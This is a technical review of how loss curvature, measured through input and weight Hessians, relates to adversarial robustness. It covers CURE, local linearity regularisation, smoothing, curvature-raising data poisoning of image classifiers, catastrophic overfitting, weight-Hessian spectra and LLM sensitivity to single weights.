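After the flattening, one-step attacks did almost as well as 20-step attacks because the eigenvalues of the Hessian H were smaller. A short step r changes the gradient by about Hr, which is small when the eigenvalues are small, so an attacker gains little by recomputing the gradient.

But making the logits less steep can also shrink the eigenvalues of the loss, even if the logits get no straighter. In the two-class linear classifier, whose logits have no curvature, making the logits eight times less steep makes the eigenvalue 64 times smaller at the same confidence. Adversarial training does lower the slope. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) found in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* that it cut the average gradient length of a ResNet-18's loss on CIFAR-100 from 19.66 to 7.99.

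Scaling the logits does not change the curvature of the decision boundary, so measuring that curvature avoids this problem. Paiton and colleagues measured it in 2026 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one with the same architecture. The adversarially trained network had flatter boundaries, both between pairs of test images and between test images and adversarial ones. The difference was larger within the adversarial subspaces than within random ones, and larger near the images than far from them. The results were largely the same for WideResNet-70, a much bigger network. The training method affected both curvature and distance more than the architecture or the test accuracy did.

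The boundary also moved away from the images. The table gives the accuracy of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 when an attacker may use only the first or only the tenth of the perpendicular directions found for each image.

| Length of perturbation | First direction | Tenth direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 65.40% | 87.20% |
| 1 | 36.33% | 73.57% |
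| 2 | 2.72% | 17.26% |

Perturbations of length 0.5 reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0% in all ten directions. Its median distance to the decision boundary was between 0.1 and 0.25, compared with 0.5 to 1 for the adversarially trained network. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by about four percentage points.

Distance and boundary curvature are also related. Enlarging a boundary fivefold around the image point preserves its shape but makes it five times as far away and reduces every principal curvature to a fifth. A flatter boundary may therefore be a result of greater distance rather than its cause. The product of curvature and distance stays the same under this enlargement, so it would be a better measure of whether training has straightened the boundary.

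The same experiment may explain why Ford and colleagues found that the nearest errors of an adversarially trained network were farther away than its error rate under noise implied. One would expect this if each image had several boundaries around it. In the 50-dimensional adversarial subspaces of Paiton and colleagues, adversarial training made the mix of neighbouring classes more even for eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes with the ResNet-50, and for six of ten with the WideResNet-70. The range of neighbouring classes widened for cats, for example, but narrowed for ships.

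### Curvature regularisation

Adversarial training might flatten the loss as a by-product of something else that makes networks robust. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature without showing them any adversarial images. They call the method CURE, for curvature regularisation.

The penalty starts from the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over Gaussian vectors z. Along the eigenvectors, ‖Hz‖² is λ₁²z₁² + … + λ_D²z_D², and each z_i² averages 1. Replacing Hz with a finite difference of gradients gives

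(1/h²) · average of ‖∇loss(x + hz) − ∇loss(x)‖²

Estimating the average would take many random vectors, because most of them have little component in the curved directions. Take again a Hessian with 20 eigenvalues of 4 and 3,052 of zero. For a random z of length 1, ‖Hz‖² averages 0.10, but along a curved direction it is 16. CURE therefore uses a single direction that is likely to be curved. The gradient is a good candidate, given its large overlap with the most curved eigenvector. Since the attacks in the tests limit the change to each pixel, the experimenters used the signs of the gradient, scaled to length 1:

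z = sign(∇loss(x)) / ‖sign(∇loss(x))‖

The weight of the penalty absorbs the factor 1/h², which leaves

‖∇loss(x + hz) − ∇loss(x)‖²

Training minimises the ordinary loss plus this penalty, multiplied by 4 for a ResNet-18 and by 8 for a WideResNet-28×10. After ordinary training, both networks were fine-tuned for 20 epochs, with h rising from 0 to 1.5 over the first five. The penalty takes two backward passes to compute, whereas strong adversarial training takes around ten to compute each attack.

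The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy on clean images and under a 20-step attack of up to 8/255 per input.

| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE achieved most of the robustness of adversarial training but lost 12 to 14 points of clean accuracy. Its curvature profile closely resembled that of the adversarially fine-tuned network. The penalty acts on only one direction per image, but the estimated sum of squared eigenvalues over all directions also fell as accuracy under attack rose. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks are robust because their curvature fell. They suggest that the remaining gap between CURE and adversarial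 training may come from higher-order effects or from a poor choice of h and the penalty weight.

A low-curvature penalty could also make attacks miss errors that are still there, so the networks need to be tested with strong attacks. In the original tests, increasing the attack from 20 steps to 100 lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that uses no gradients left it at 44.5%. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) later tested two CURE networks with an attack that targets nine wrong classes in turn and sets its step sizes automatically. The attack maximises a ratio of logit differences, which, unlike the cross-entropy, does not change when the logits are rescaled. Under this attack, the two networks had accuracies of 38.50% and 33.70%, compared with 44.28% for a standard adversarially trained network.

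*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* reports a similar 37.57% for a published CURE network under its strongest attack. A CURE network retrained with a smooth activation function and a different learning-rate schedule reached 45.43%, compared with 48.79% for adversarial training under the same conditions. CURE's robustness is therefore mostly real, but somewhat lower than adversarial training's.

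The experiment still does not isolate curvature, because a network can reduce the penalty by reducing its slope. Suppose a two-class linear classifier gives an image a probability of 0.9, and z points along the gradient. If w has length 4, ‖Hz‖ is 0.09 × 16 = 1.44 and the boundary is 0.55 away. Halving w, with b adjusted to keep the probability at 0.9, lowers ‖Hz‖ to 0.36 and moves the boundary to 1.10. The penalty, which is proportional to ‖Hz‖², falls to a sixteenth and the image becomes twice as robust, although the logits are linear in the input both before and after. When Srinivas and colleagues trained a network with CURE, its average slope fell from 19.66 to 8.86.

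### Local linearity regularisation

CURE compares two gradients a fixed distance apart. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* instead looks for the point within the attack limit at which a straight-line prediction of the loss fails most badly:

γ = max |loss(x + r) − loss(x) − g·r|

The maximum is taken over all perturbations r within the limit. If γ is zero, the loss is exactly linear within that limit. Any permitted perturbation changes the loss by at most |g·r| + γ, so an attacker can exploit the slope, the departure from linearity, or both. The training method, local linearity regularisation, deliberately lowers both slope and curvature by penalising γ and the value of |g·r| at the point where the linear prediction fails most.

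On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, a WideResNet trained with local linearity regularisation had an accuracy of 86.28% on clean images and 52.81% under the strongest attack in the paper. Under attack, the same architecture had an accuracy of 49.79% after adversarial training and 45.51% after CURE. The 2020 evaluation paper tested 49 published defences with its full set of attacks and found lower accuracies than their papers had reported for all except local linearity regularisation, which had 52.84%. For 13 of the defences, the accuracy was more than ten points lower than reported.

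The paper also tested the penalty on γ alone, without the slope term:

| Data and attack | γ only | γ and slope |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, strongest attack | 49.38% | 51.13% |
| ImageNet, limit of 4/255 | 41.30% | 47.00% |

At first sight, the first column looks like the evidence one would want for curvature, since the penalty on non-linearity accounts for nearly all of the robustness on CIFAR-10. However, an appendix to the same paper proves that, for the cross-entropy, γ also limits the slope. Apart from the error of an approximation, the slope term obeys

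|g·r| ≤ √(2γ / p_y)

where p_y is the probability of the correct class. If p_y is 0.5 and γ is 0.01, the slope cannot contribute more than 0.2 to the loss. This follows from the softmax term of the Hessian. When the logits have different slopes along a direction, the probabilities change, and the loss bends. A loss can be both steep and nearly straight only where p_y is small, so that the network already gets the image wrong. For correctly classified images, a penalty on non-linearity is also a penalty on slope, whether or not the formula contains a slope term.

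### Low-curvature networks

Srinivas and colleagues came closest to changing curvature alone. They designed a network whose layers are nearly straight, and left its overall slope free. Their starting point is the chain rule. For two functions of one variable applied in turn, f₁ and then f₂, the ratio of the second derivative to the first is

f₁″/f₁′ + f₁′ · f₂″/f₂′

The curvature of the whole, relative to its slope, thus depends on the curvature of each layer and on the slopes of the layers before it. The design controls both. It replaces the ReLU with a smooth function,

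(1/β) log((1 + exp(βx)) / 2)

which approaches the ReLU when β is large and the straight line x/2 when β is small. Training learns β for each layer and penalises large values. The convolutional layers cannot stretch any input by a factor of more than 1, and another penalty limits the stretching in the normalisation layers.

They compared this design with other methods using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Slope means the average length of the loss gradient, and curvature means the average size of the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, both measured on test images. The last two columns give accuracy under attacks of limited Euclidean length.

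| Training | Slope | Curvature | Clean accuracy | Length 0.1 | Length 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.66 | 6,062 | 77.42% | 37.55% | 16.11% |
| Low-curvature design | 22.04 | 1,144 | 77.16% | 39.72% | 17.66% |
| Smooth activation and weight decay | 18.08 | 1,053 | 77.44% | 38.04% | 16.20% |
| Slope penalty | 8.86 | 777 | 77.20% | 61.06% | 38.09% |
| CURE | 8.86 | 979 | 76.48% | 61.28% | 39.04% |
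| Low-curvature design and slope penalty | 9.87 | 154 | 77.29% | 63.36% | 42.70% |
| Adversarial | 7.99 | 501 | 76.96% | 64.70% | 44.98% |

Two of the methods cut the curvature to less than a fifth without reducing the slope much, and they raised accuracy under attack by at most two points. Every method that roughly halved the slope raised accuracy under attack by more than 20 points. CURE and the slope penalty ended with the same slope and nearly the same robustness. This is strong evidence that CURE works largely through the slope.

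Curvature did make a difference once the slope was low. Adding the low-curvature design to the slope penalty again reduced the curvature to a fifth and raised the slope slightly. Accuracy under attack improved by 0.8 points for perturbations of length 0.05, 2.3 at 0.1, 3.8 at 0.15 and 4.6 at 0.2. The gain grew with the length of the perturbation, as one would expect from the second-order term. The longest perturbation here was 0.2, while an attack of 8/255 per input can reach a length of 1.74, so curvature may matter more in the usual tests.

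The result also depends on the scale at which one measures curvature. The ordinary network used a smooth function with β = 1,000, which is almost a ReLU, so its Hessian reflects very sharp bends over very short distances. For a perturbation of length 0.1, the averages in the table would give a slope term of 2 and a curvature term of 30. If a typical loss rose by 30, the probability of the correct class would drop to about one in ten trillion, and the network would misclassify almost every attacked image. Most of the measured curvature must therefore fade within a distance much shorter than 0.1, or belong to a minority of images. Removing it need not change how the loss curves over the length of an attack. The experiment is good evidence that curvature at a point is not the main cause of fragility, but weaker evidence about curvature on the scale that CURE penalises.

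Srinivas and colleagues divide the Hessian's size by the gradient's length to get a "normalized curvature" that is meant to be independent of slope. Multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't change this ratio, but for a two-class linear classifier it equals p‖w‖, which still grows with the slope of the logits. The softmax may therefore explain why a penalty on slope also lowered the normalized curvature from 271 to 89, an effect they call unexpected.

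### Randomized smoothing

Averaging can also remove sharp bends. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proposed in 2019, adds Gaussian noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Srinivas and colleagues note that this turns any classifier into a smooth one with a formal guarantee of robustness.

Let q be the probability that a noisy copy of x gets a particular label. However jagged the original network is, the slope of q is at most 0.40/σ in any direction and its curvature at most 0.48/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0.25, the limits are 1.6 and 7.7. If q is above one half, the most common label cannot change within a distance of

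σΦ⁻¹(q)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian probability function Φ. For q = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, this distance is 0.58. In practice, one estimates q from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

Smoothing caps both the slope and the curvature of q, but the lower slope does not by itself protect an image. If the original boundary is flat and at distance ρ from the image, q is Φ(ρ/σ) and the guaranteed distance is exactly ρ, so the averaged classifier has the same boundary as before, even though its output changes more gradually. Smoothing an unchanged network can move the boundary only where the boundary is not flat. For example, if a narrow region of a wrong class comes close to the image, few noisy copies of the image fall inside it, so the region has little effect on the averaged classifier's output.

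Comparing the same network with and without averaging would therefore be a fair test of how much the shape of the boundary contributes to robustness. But ordinary networks misclassify many very noisy images, so people who use smoothing usually train the network on noisy images first. This training can also change the slope, so the final system's robustness may come from the slope, the shape of the boundary, or both.

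### Poisoned data that raises curvature

If flattening the loss makes networks robust, increasing its curvature should make them fragile. He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Deferred Poisoning*, tried to increase the curvature by altering only the training data. They changed each image by at most 3/255 per input value and left its label correct. They wanted a network that performs normally in ordinary tests but fails easily when its inputs are later perturbed.

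To compute the changes, they repeatedly trained a network on both the clean and the altered images, then adjusted the changes to keep the loss low while raising the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the input Hessian. Computing a full Hessian took about 8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, so they used a single Hessian-vector product instead, which took 0.008 seconds. They then trained other networks on the altered images. The table compares these with networks trained on clean images. The last two columns give the average length of the shortest perturbation DeepFool found, as a percentage of the length of the image.

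| Data and network | Accuracy, clean data | Accuracy, poisoned data | Perturbation, clean data | Perturbation, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 72% | 72% | 0.28% | 0.09% |
| TinyImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 74% | 73% | 0.24% | 0.08% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 89% | 75% | 1.19% | 0.32% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81% | 76% | 1.24% | 0.39% |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 95% | 88% | 5.39% | 1.10% |

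On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the poisoned networks were as accurate as the others, but perturbations only a third as long could make them misclassify an image. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, accuracy fell by 5 to 14 points, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that it stayed almost the same. A developer would probably notice a drop from 89% to 75%.

The poisoned networks were also less robust to random noise. Gaussian noise lowered the accuracy of the clean VGG16 on CIFAR-10 from 89% to 80%, and that of the poisoned one from 75% to 45%. He and colleagues see this as further support for curvature, but a few strongly curved directions would hardly change the effect of random noise. A closer boundary more simply explains both this result and the shorter perturbations that DeepFool found. The clean network lost about 10% of its correct answers to noise and the poisoned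 one 40%. The formula for a flat boundary converts these losses to distances of 1.28σ and 0.25σ, so the boundary would be five times closer after poisoning. DeepFool's perturbations became 3.7 times shorter, which is similar given how rough the calculation is.

The paper does not report the slope or the spectrum of the poisoned networks. The quantity it maximises grows with the slope of the logits as well as with their curvature, so the poison may have worked by making the logits steeper. The defence it proposes, a penalty on input curvature during training, may also have worked by changing the slope rather than the curvature. The penalty raised the shortest one-step perturbation for the poisoned VGG16 from 0.58% to 1.72% of the image's length, close to the clean network's 1.86%.

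### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training can also create curvature. Training against one-step attacks, as in the runs by Teymourian and colleagues, can suddenly leave a network with almost no accuracy under stronger attacks, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* shows how sharply the outcome depends on the number of attack steps used in training, for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10:

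| Accuracy | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On clean images | 84.42% | 83.67% | 87.70% | 87.20% | 86.78% |
| Under a strong attack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45.91% | 46.03% | 46.14% |

The measure of non-linearity, γ, was around 10 for networks trained with one or two steps and around 0.1 for those trained with four or more.

One-step training checks the loss at a single point per image, the end of a full-length step. The network can lower the loss there by becoming flatter everywhere, as intended, or by curving the loss so that it is low at that point but still high closer to the image. Suppose the loss rises by 2 over the first quarter of the step, then returns to its starting value by three quarters and stays there. The training attack finds no increase, but an attacker who takes a quarter of the step raises the loss by the full 2. This would explain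 why one of Teymourian and colleagues' networks withstood longer steps better than shorter ones. Training also stops correcting errors once its attack no longer finds them, which helps explain why the collapse is so sudden.

Penalising non-linearity can prevent the collapse. With two attack steps, adversarial training left 0% accuracy under the strongest attack, while training on γ alone left 44.50%. With one step, the γ penalty also failed, leaving 1.60%. CURE uses a single direction per image, the same one as a one-step attack, but avoids the collapse because it compares the gradients at two nearby points instead of using the loss at one distant point.

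In these networks, curvature keeps weak attacks from finding nearby errors. Flattening the curved directions makes the attacks used in training effective again, and training can then push the errors farther away. This role differs from the one curvature plays in the common explanation of fragility.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

The strongest robust networks still come from adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a robust accuracy of 70.69% for a 2023 network by Wang and colleagues. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks the same group's network fifth on the RobustBench leaderboard, where a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues is first, so the best result is at least 70.69%. Local linearity regularisation reached about 53% in 2019.

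*VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and found that adversarial training still substantially reduces accuracy on clean images. The robust CIFAR-10 networks it tested at this limit classified 82% to 94% of clean images correctly, while its best ordinary network reached 99.44%.

Recent work on curvature has turned partly to other goals, such as keeping attributions stable. For that purpose, Mehrpanah and colleagues in 2026 compared explicit penalties on input curvature with methods that need less computation, such as a larger learning rate or a smoother activation function. The explicit penalties made training about four times slower, mainly because they require second derivatives. The comparison does not establish how well any of these methods protect a network's labels under attack.

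## The Hessian with respect to the weights

The best-known spectra of trained classifiers come from the weight Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. These spectra look much like those of the input Hessian, but changing the weights affects the network's response to every image, whereas an attacker leaves the weights fixed and changes a single image.

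### A bulk near zero and a few outliers

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning: Singularity and Beyond*, computed the full weight Hessian of networks small enough to allow it. After training on 1,000 MNIST digits, almost all the eigenvalues lay in a "bulk" around zero, and a few large positive outliers lay far from it. In a simpler test, they trained networks to separate two clouds of points in a plane. Networks with 18 to 434 weights all had two outliers, and the extra weights only added eigenvalues near zero. When the clouds overlapped more, the two outliers grew. They concluded that the bulk depends on the size of the network and the outliers on the data.

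Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) then varied the number of classes in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 30 units to separate 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 clusters of points in 100 dimensions. In the main plot, the number of eigenvalues above a visible gap equals the number of classes. The appendix shows that the count depends on how one defines an outlier. For one ReLU network with 20 classes, cutting the list of eigenvalues at the largest gap gives 4 outliers, while cutting it at the largest ratio between neighbours gives 21.

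These networks had only a few thousand weights. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, studied networks with 460,000 to more than 10 million weights. They ran the Lanczos algorithm from random starting vectors to estimate the density of the spectrum, meaning the share of eigenvalues near each value. The algorithm produces a small matrix, and the squared first entry of each of its eigenvectors estimates the share of Hessian eigenvalues near the corresponding eigenvalue of the small matrix. On an MNIST network with 15,910 weights, for which they could also compute the exact density, the area between the estimated and exact curves was only 0.0012.

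In ResNet and VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero for nearly all of training. A network with 10 million weights could still have up to 1,000 larger ones. The outliers were prominent in networks without batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using the mean and spread of the current batch, and much weaker in networks with it. When Ghorbani and colleagues computed the mean and spread from the whole dataset instead, the outliers came back and training slowed down. One outlier per class is therefore a common pattern, but it doesn't hold for every network.

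There is less evidence for language models. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimates the spectrum of an open-weight OpenAI model with 120 billion weights, using ten Lanczos steps and passages of 64 tokens. The spectrum has very large negative eigenvalues, so the loss on this text would fall steeply if the weights moved in some directions. The paper calls its plot of the spectrum only indicative, because OpenAI has not published the training data.

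### Where the outliers come from

The weight Hessian splits into the same two terms as the input Hessian, one from the softmax and one from the curvature of the logits, each averaged over the training images. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (Papyan, 2018) computed the spectrum of each term for VGG11, a convolutional network with 28 million weights. On MNIST, the outliers appeared in the softmax term at about the same positions as in the full Hessian, and were absent from the logit term. The logit term accounted for most of the bulk. Papyan found that the logit term was never negligible and was sometimes the larger of the two, although Sagun and colleagues had suggested that one could ignore it late in training.

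The softmax term averages the outer products of vectors with themselves, one vector for each pair of image and class. These vectors describe how the logits change with the weights. *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (Papyan, 2019) found that the vectors for images of the same class cluster tightly around a common mean. Suppose this mean has length 1, and each image adds a deviation of length 1 in a random direction among 1,000. The mean then produces an eigenvalue of about 1, while the deviations produce 1,000 eigenvalues of about 0.001. Ten classes with well-separated means give ten large eigenvalues.

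*Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) describes a finer pattern. With ten classes, the spectrum has one very large eigenvalue, nine smaller outliers, about 90 still smaller eigenvalues, and the bulk. Papyan attributes the largest to the mean over all classes, the nine to differences between the class means, and the 90 to differences between pairings of a true class with an incorrect one. To test each attribution, he subtracts the corresponding matrix and checks whether that part of the spectrum disappears. In the 2018 paper, subtracting the matrix of class means removed the outliers of a VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10.

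The weight Hessian has about ten outlier eigenvalues only because images of the same class affect the weights in similar ways. By contrast, the softmax term of the input Hessian has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, whatever the network has learned.

### Why most weight directions are flat

In a linear network with one hidden unit, the output is w₂w₁x. All pairs of weights with a product of 6, such as (2, 3) and (1, 6), give the same output for every x. The loss is constant along this curve, so at a minimum the weight Hessian has a zero eigenvalue in the direction of the curve. Wider linear networks have many more ways to change the weights without changing the output, because the next layer can cancel any invertible matrix inserted after the hidden layer. With 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, 400 of the 460 eigenvalues are zero at the minimum.

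In July 2026, Kühn and Rosenow argued in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* that the bulk comes from what remains of these symmetries in nonlinear networks. A ReLU network breaks the symmetries that mix different units but keeps some others exactly. For example, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the network's output. Kühn and Rosenow gradually turned the linear network with 460 weights into a ReLU network by multiplying negative values by 1 − ε and raising ε from 0 to 1. Most of the zero eigenvalues rose only in proportion to ε². The finished ReLU network had 63 large eigenvalues, and the eigenvectors of the small ones still lay almost entirely within the linear network's flat directions.

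They then trained a fully connected ReLU network with 410,880 weights on CIFAR-10 images rescaled to vary equally along 100 input directions and very little along the others. A linear network with these inputs would have 900 curved directions, 100 for each of the nine independent differences between logits. The other 409,980 would be flat, 383,232 because of symmetries and 26,748 because of the nearly constant inputs. The first 5,000 eigenvectors of the trained network's Hessian covered 95% of the 900-dimensional curved subspace, so the remaining eigenvectors must lie almost entirely in the flat subspace.

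This is good evidence for fully connected networks, although the one tested reached only 53% test accuracy and the separation was less sharp without the rescaling. The convolutional test used a small one-dimensional network with random weights. The explanation does not apply to the input Hessian, because moving the weights along an exact symmetry does not change the network's output for any image, including adversarial ones.

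Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, derived the large eigenvalues of linear networks from the data. Their theory uses squared error and assumes whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. It also assumes that neighbouring layers have matching singular values. If the variance of each input is 1 and a network with L layers fits the labels exactly, the largest eigenvalue is

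L · α^(1 − 1/L)

where α is the share of training images in the largest class. For two layers and ten equal classes, this is 0.63. If one class makes up half the images, it is 1.41.

Singh and colleagues tested this prediction by dropping the assumptions one at a time. It held when they started from standard random weights, whose layers do not match, and a network with the nonlinear tanh function followed roughly the same trend. It failed with raw inputs, where the largest eigenvalue no longer rose consistently with the share of the largest class. Raw photographs are far from whitened, so the formula is of little use for understanding ordinary image classifiers.

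The paper also states that, in a network with matching layers, the number of non-zero eigenvalues cannot exceed the square of the smallest layer's width. This limit is too low when the input is wider than the narrowest layer. For example, take a network with output w(ax₁ + bx₂), weights w = 1, a = 1 and b = 0, and whitened inputs with variance 1. Its Hessian has eigenvalues 2, 1 and 0, so two are non-zero, but the stated limit is one. Kühn and Rosenow's count for linear networks, inputs times outputs, gives two. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs and ten classes, the paper's limit is 100 and Kühn and Rosenow's count is 30,720. Even the larger number is only 7% of the 410,880 weights in the network above, so most eigenvalues would still be zero.

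### Random and chosen changes to the weights

The averaging argument for noisy images applies to weights too. If each weight receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, the curvature term raises the loss by an average of ½σ² times the sum of the eigenvalues. Suppose a network has a million weights, and its Hessian has ten eigenvalues of 100 and the rest zero. Noise with σ = 0.001 has a total length of about 1 and raises the loss by 0.0005 on average. A step of the same length along one of the ten curved directions would raise it by 50, if the quadratic approximation held that far. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) therefore measures average-case and worst-case flatness separately.

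Rounding is the most common source of small weight errors. To save memory, developers store weights with fewer digits, which moves each weight to the nearest point on a grid. If the grid spacing is s, the errors have a variance of about s²/12, and if they behave like independent noise, they raise the loss by s²/24 times the sum of the eigenvalues. Fine rounding should therefore do little harm, but each binary digit dropped doubles s and makes the rise in loss four times as large. Some developers train language models to work with rounded weights, and *WinQ* (2026) aims to speed up this training.

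Flat directions also contribute to the average damage from random noise. In a ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, Ghorbani and colleagues found that eigenvalues near zero made up almost half of the sum of absolute eigenvalues. If most of these eigenvalues are positive, their directions cause nearly half of the damage. In a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, by contrast, the sums of the positive and negative eigenvalues were almost equal in magnitude, 0.449 and 0.434, so their average effects would nearly cancel.

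Curvature explains a network's fragility to changes in its weights better than its fragility to changes in the image. Training drives the average gradient of the loss with respect to the weights towards zero, so small changes to the weights increase the loss mainly through curvature. Training does not drive the gradient of the logits with respect to the image towards zero, and that gradient is enough to make even a linear classifier fragile.

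Removing a few weights can severely damage a large language model. Researchers usually measure the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model that guesses evenly among 100 tokens has a perplexity of 100. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) set to zero a few weights that an earlier study had identified as critical. In OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice science questions fell less, from 73.3% to 60.5%, while the smaller OLMo-1B dropped to 27.0%, close to guessing. Perplexity rose similarly in three other models. In five further models, removing weights chosen only for their size had no measurable effect.

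*Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that multiplying one particular weight in LLaMA2-13B by four made the model produce nonsense, and multiplying it by ten raised its perplexity to 4,363. Altering other weights of the same kind at random had no noticeable effect. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that switching off 3 of more than 1.1 billion neurons in a model with 72 billion weights raised perplexity by up to 20 orders of magnitude. Each neuron has many connections, so this changes far more than three weights.

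These cases resemble the contrast between random noise and adversarial perturbations, but they are weak evidence about the Hessian's eigenvalues. Removing a weight or multiplying it by ten is a large change, and the Hessian describes the loss only near the trained weights. A weight could be essential to the model even if the loss hardly curves along it near its trained value.

### Weight curvature and robustness to perturbed images

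In 2018, Yao and colleagues tested whether the eigenvalues of the weight Hessian predict how well a network withstands adversarial images. The table shows test results for four versions of their small CIFAR-10 network, trained with different batch sizes, under the same one-step attack, which changed each input value by up to 0.02. Without an attack, all four networks classified 77% to 79% of the test images correctly.

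| Batch size | Largest weight eigenvalue | Largest input eigenvalue | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 33 | 201 | 30.4% |
| 128 | 138 | 128 | 25.2% |
| 512 | 886 | 100 | 12.9% |
| 2,048 | 3,769 | 240 | 3.8% |

Unlike the input eigenvalue, the weight eigenvalue rose steadily as robustness fell. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 followed the same pattern. When the batch size rose from 64 to 256, its largest weight eigenvalue on test images rose from 10 to 148, and its accuracy under attack fell from 34.5% to 28.4%.

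Yao and colleagues argue that weight curvature does not generally determine robustness. Their counterexample is the squared error (θx − y)², with one weight θ and one input x. Its second derivative is 2x² with respect to the weight and 2θ² with respect to the input. Doubling θ therefore makes the input curvature four times as large and leaves the weight curvature unchanged. In their experiments, the batch size may have affected weight curvature and robustness separately.

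Rescaling a ReLU network can change the largest eigenvalue of its weight Hessian without changing its adversarial perturbations. Suppose a unit has incoming and outgoing weights of 1 and an input of 1. If the output fits the target exactly, the Hessian of half the squared error with respect to these weights has a largest eigenvalue of 1² + 1² = 2. Changing the weights to 10 and 0.1 raises this eigenvalue to about 100, but the network still computes the same function and so has the same adversarial perturbations. Yao and colleagues argue that this problem does not affect comparisons between copies of one network trained with different settings.

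A weight change also affects all images together, while an attacker can perturb each one separately. If the first layer multiplies an image x by a matrix W, replacing W with W + WA has the same effect as moving every image from x to x + Ax. A flat loss therefore limits the average damage when a single matrix A with small entries moves all the images. But suppose two images are 0.1 apart, and an attacker moves them by 0.1 each in perpendicular directions. To produce the same movements, A would have to turn a difference of length 0.1 into one of length 0.14, so it could not be small. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) concludes that the resulting bound is almost vacuous for independent perturbations. Averaging can also hide large changes in the loss for single images.

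There is better evidence for the reverse, that adversarial training affects weight curvature. Another of Yao and colleagues' networks had noticeably smaller eigenvalues of the weight Hessian after ten more epochs of training on perturbed CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy on one-step adversarial images rose from 15% to 63%, but the experimenters had computed those images for the original network. Accuracy would probably have been lower on images computed for the retrained one.

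Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, tracked the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the weights throughout training. In ordinary training by gradient descent with step size η, this eigenvalue typically rises to about 2/η (200 for a step size of 0.01) and then oscillates around it. Above 2/η, a step along the most curved direction lands farther from the minimum than it started. In adversarial training, the eigenvalue also rose at first, but then oscillated with a downward trend and ended well below 2/η. This held for several architectures, datasets and ways of generating the adversarial images. Feng and Paudice computed the Hessian on the perturbed images, so the result applies to the loss under attack, not the loss on clean images.

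A loss that is flat with respect to the weights does not guarantee robustness, even among adversarially trained networks. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), stopping adversarial training early gave the flattest loss and the smallest gap between robustness on training and test images, but not the highest robustness on test images. The gap can be small without high robustness because a network that is equally fragile on both sets has no gap. The paper concludes that flatness improves robustness on new images only if the network is already robust on the training images.
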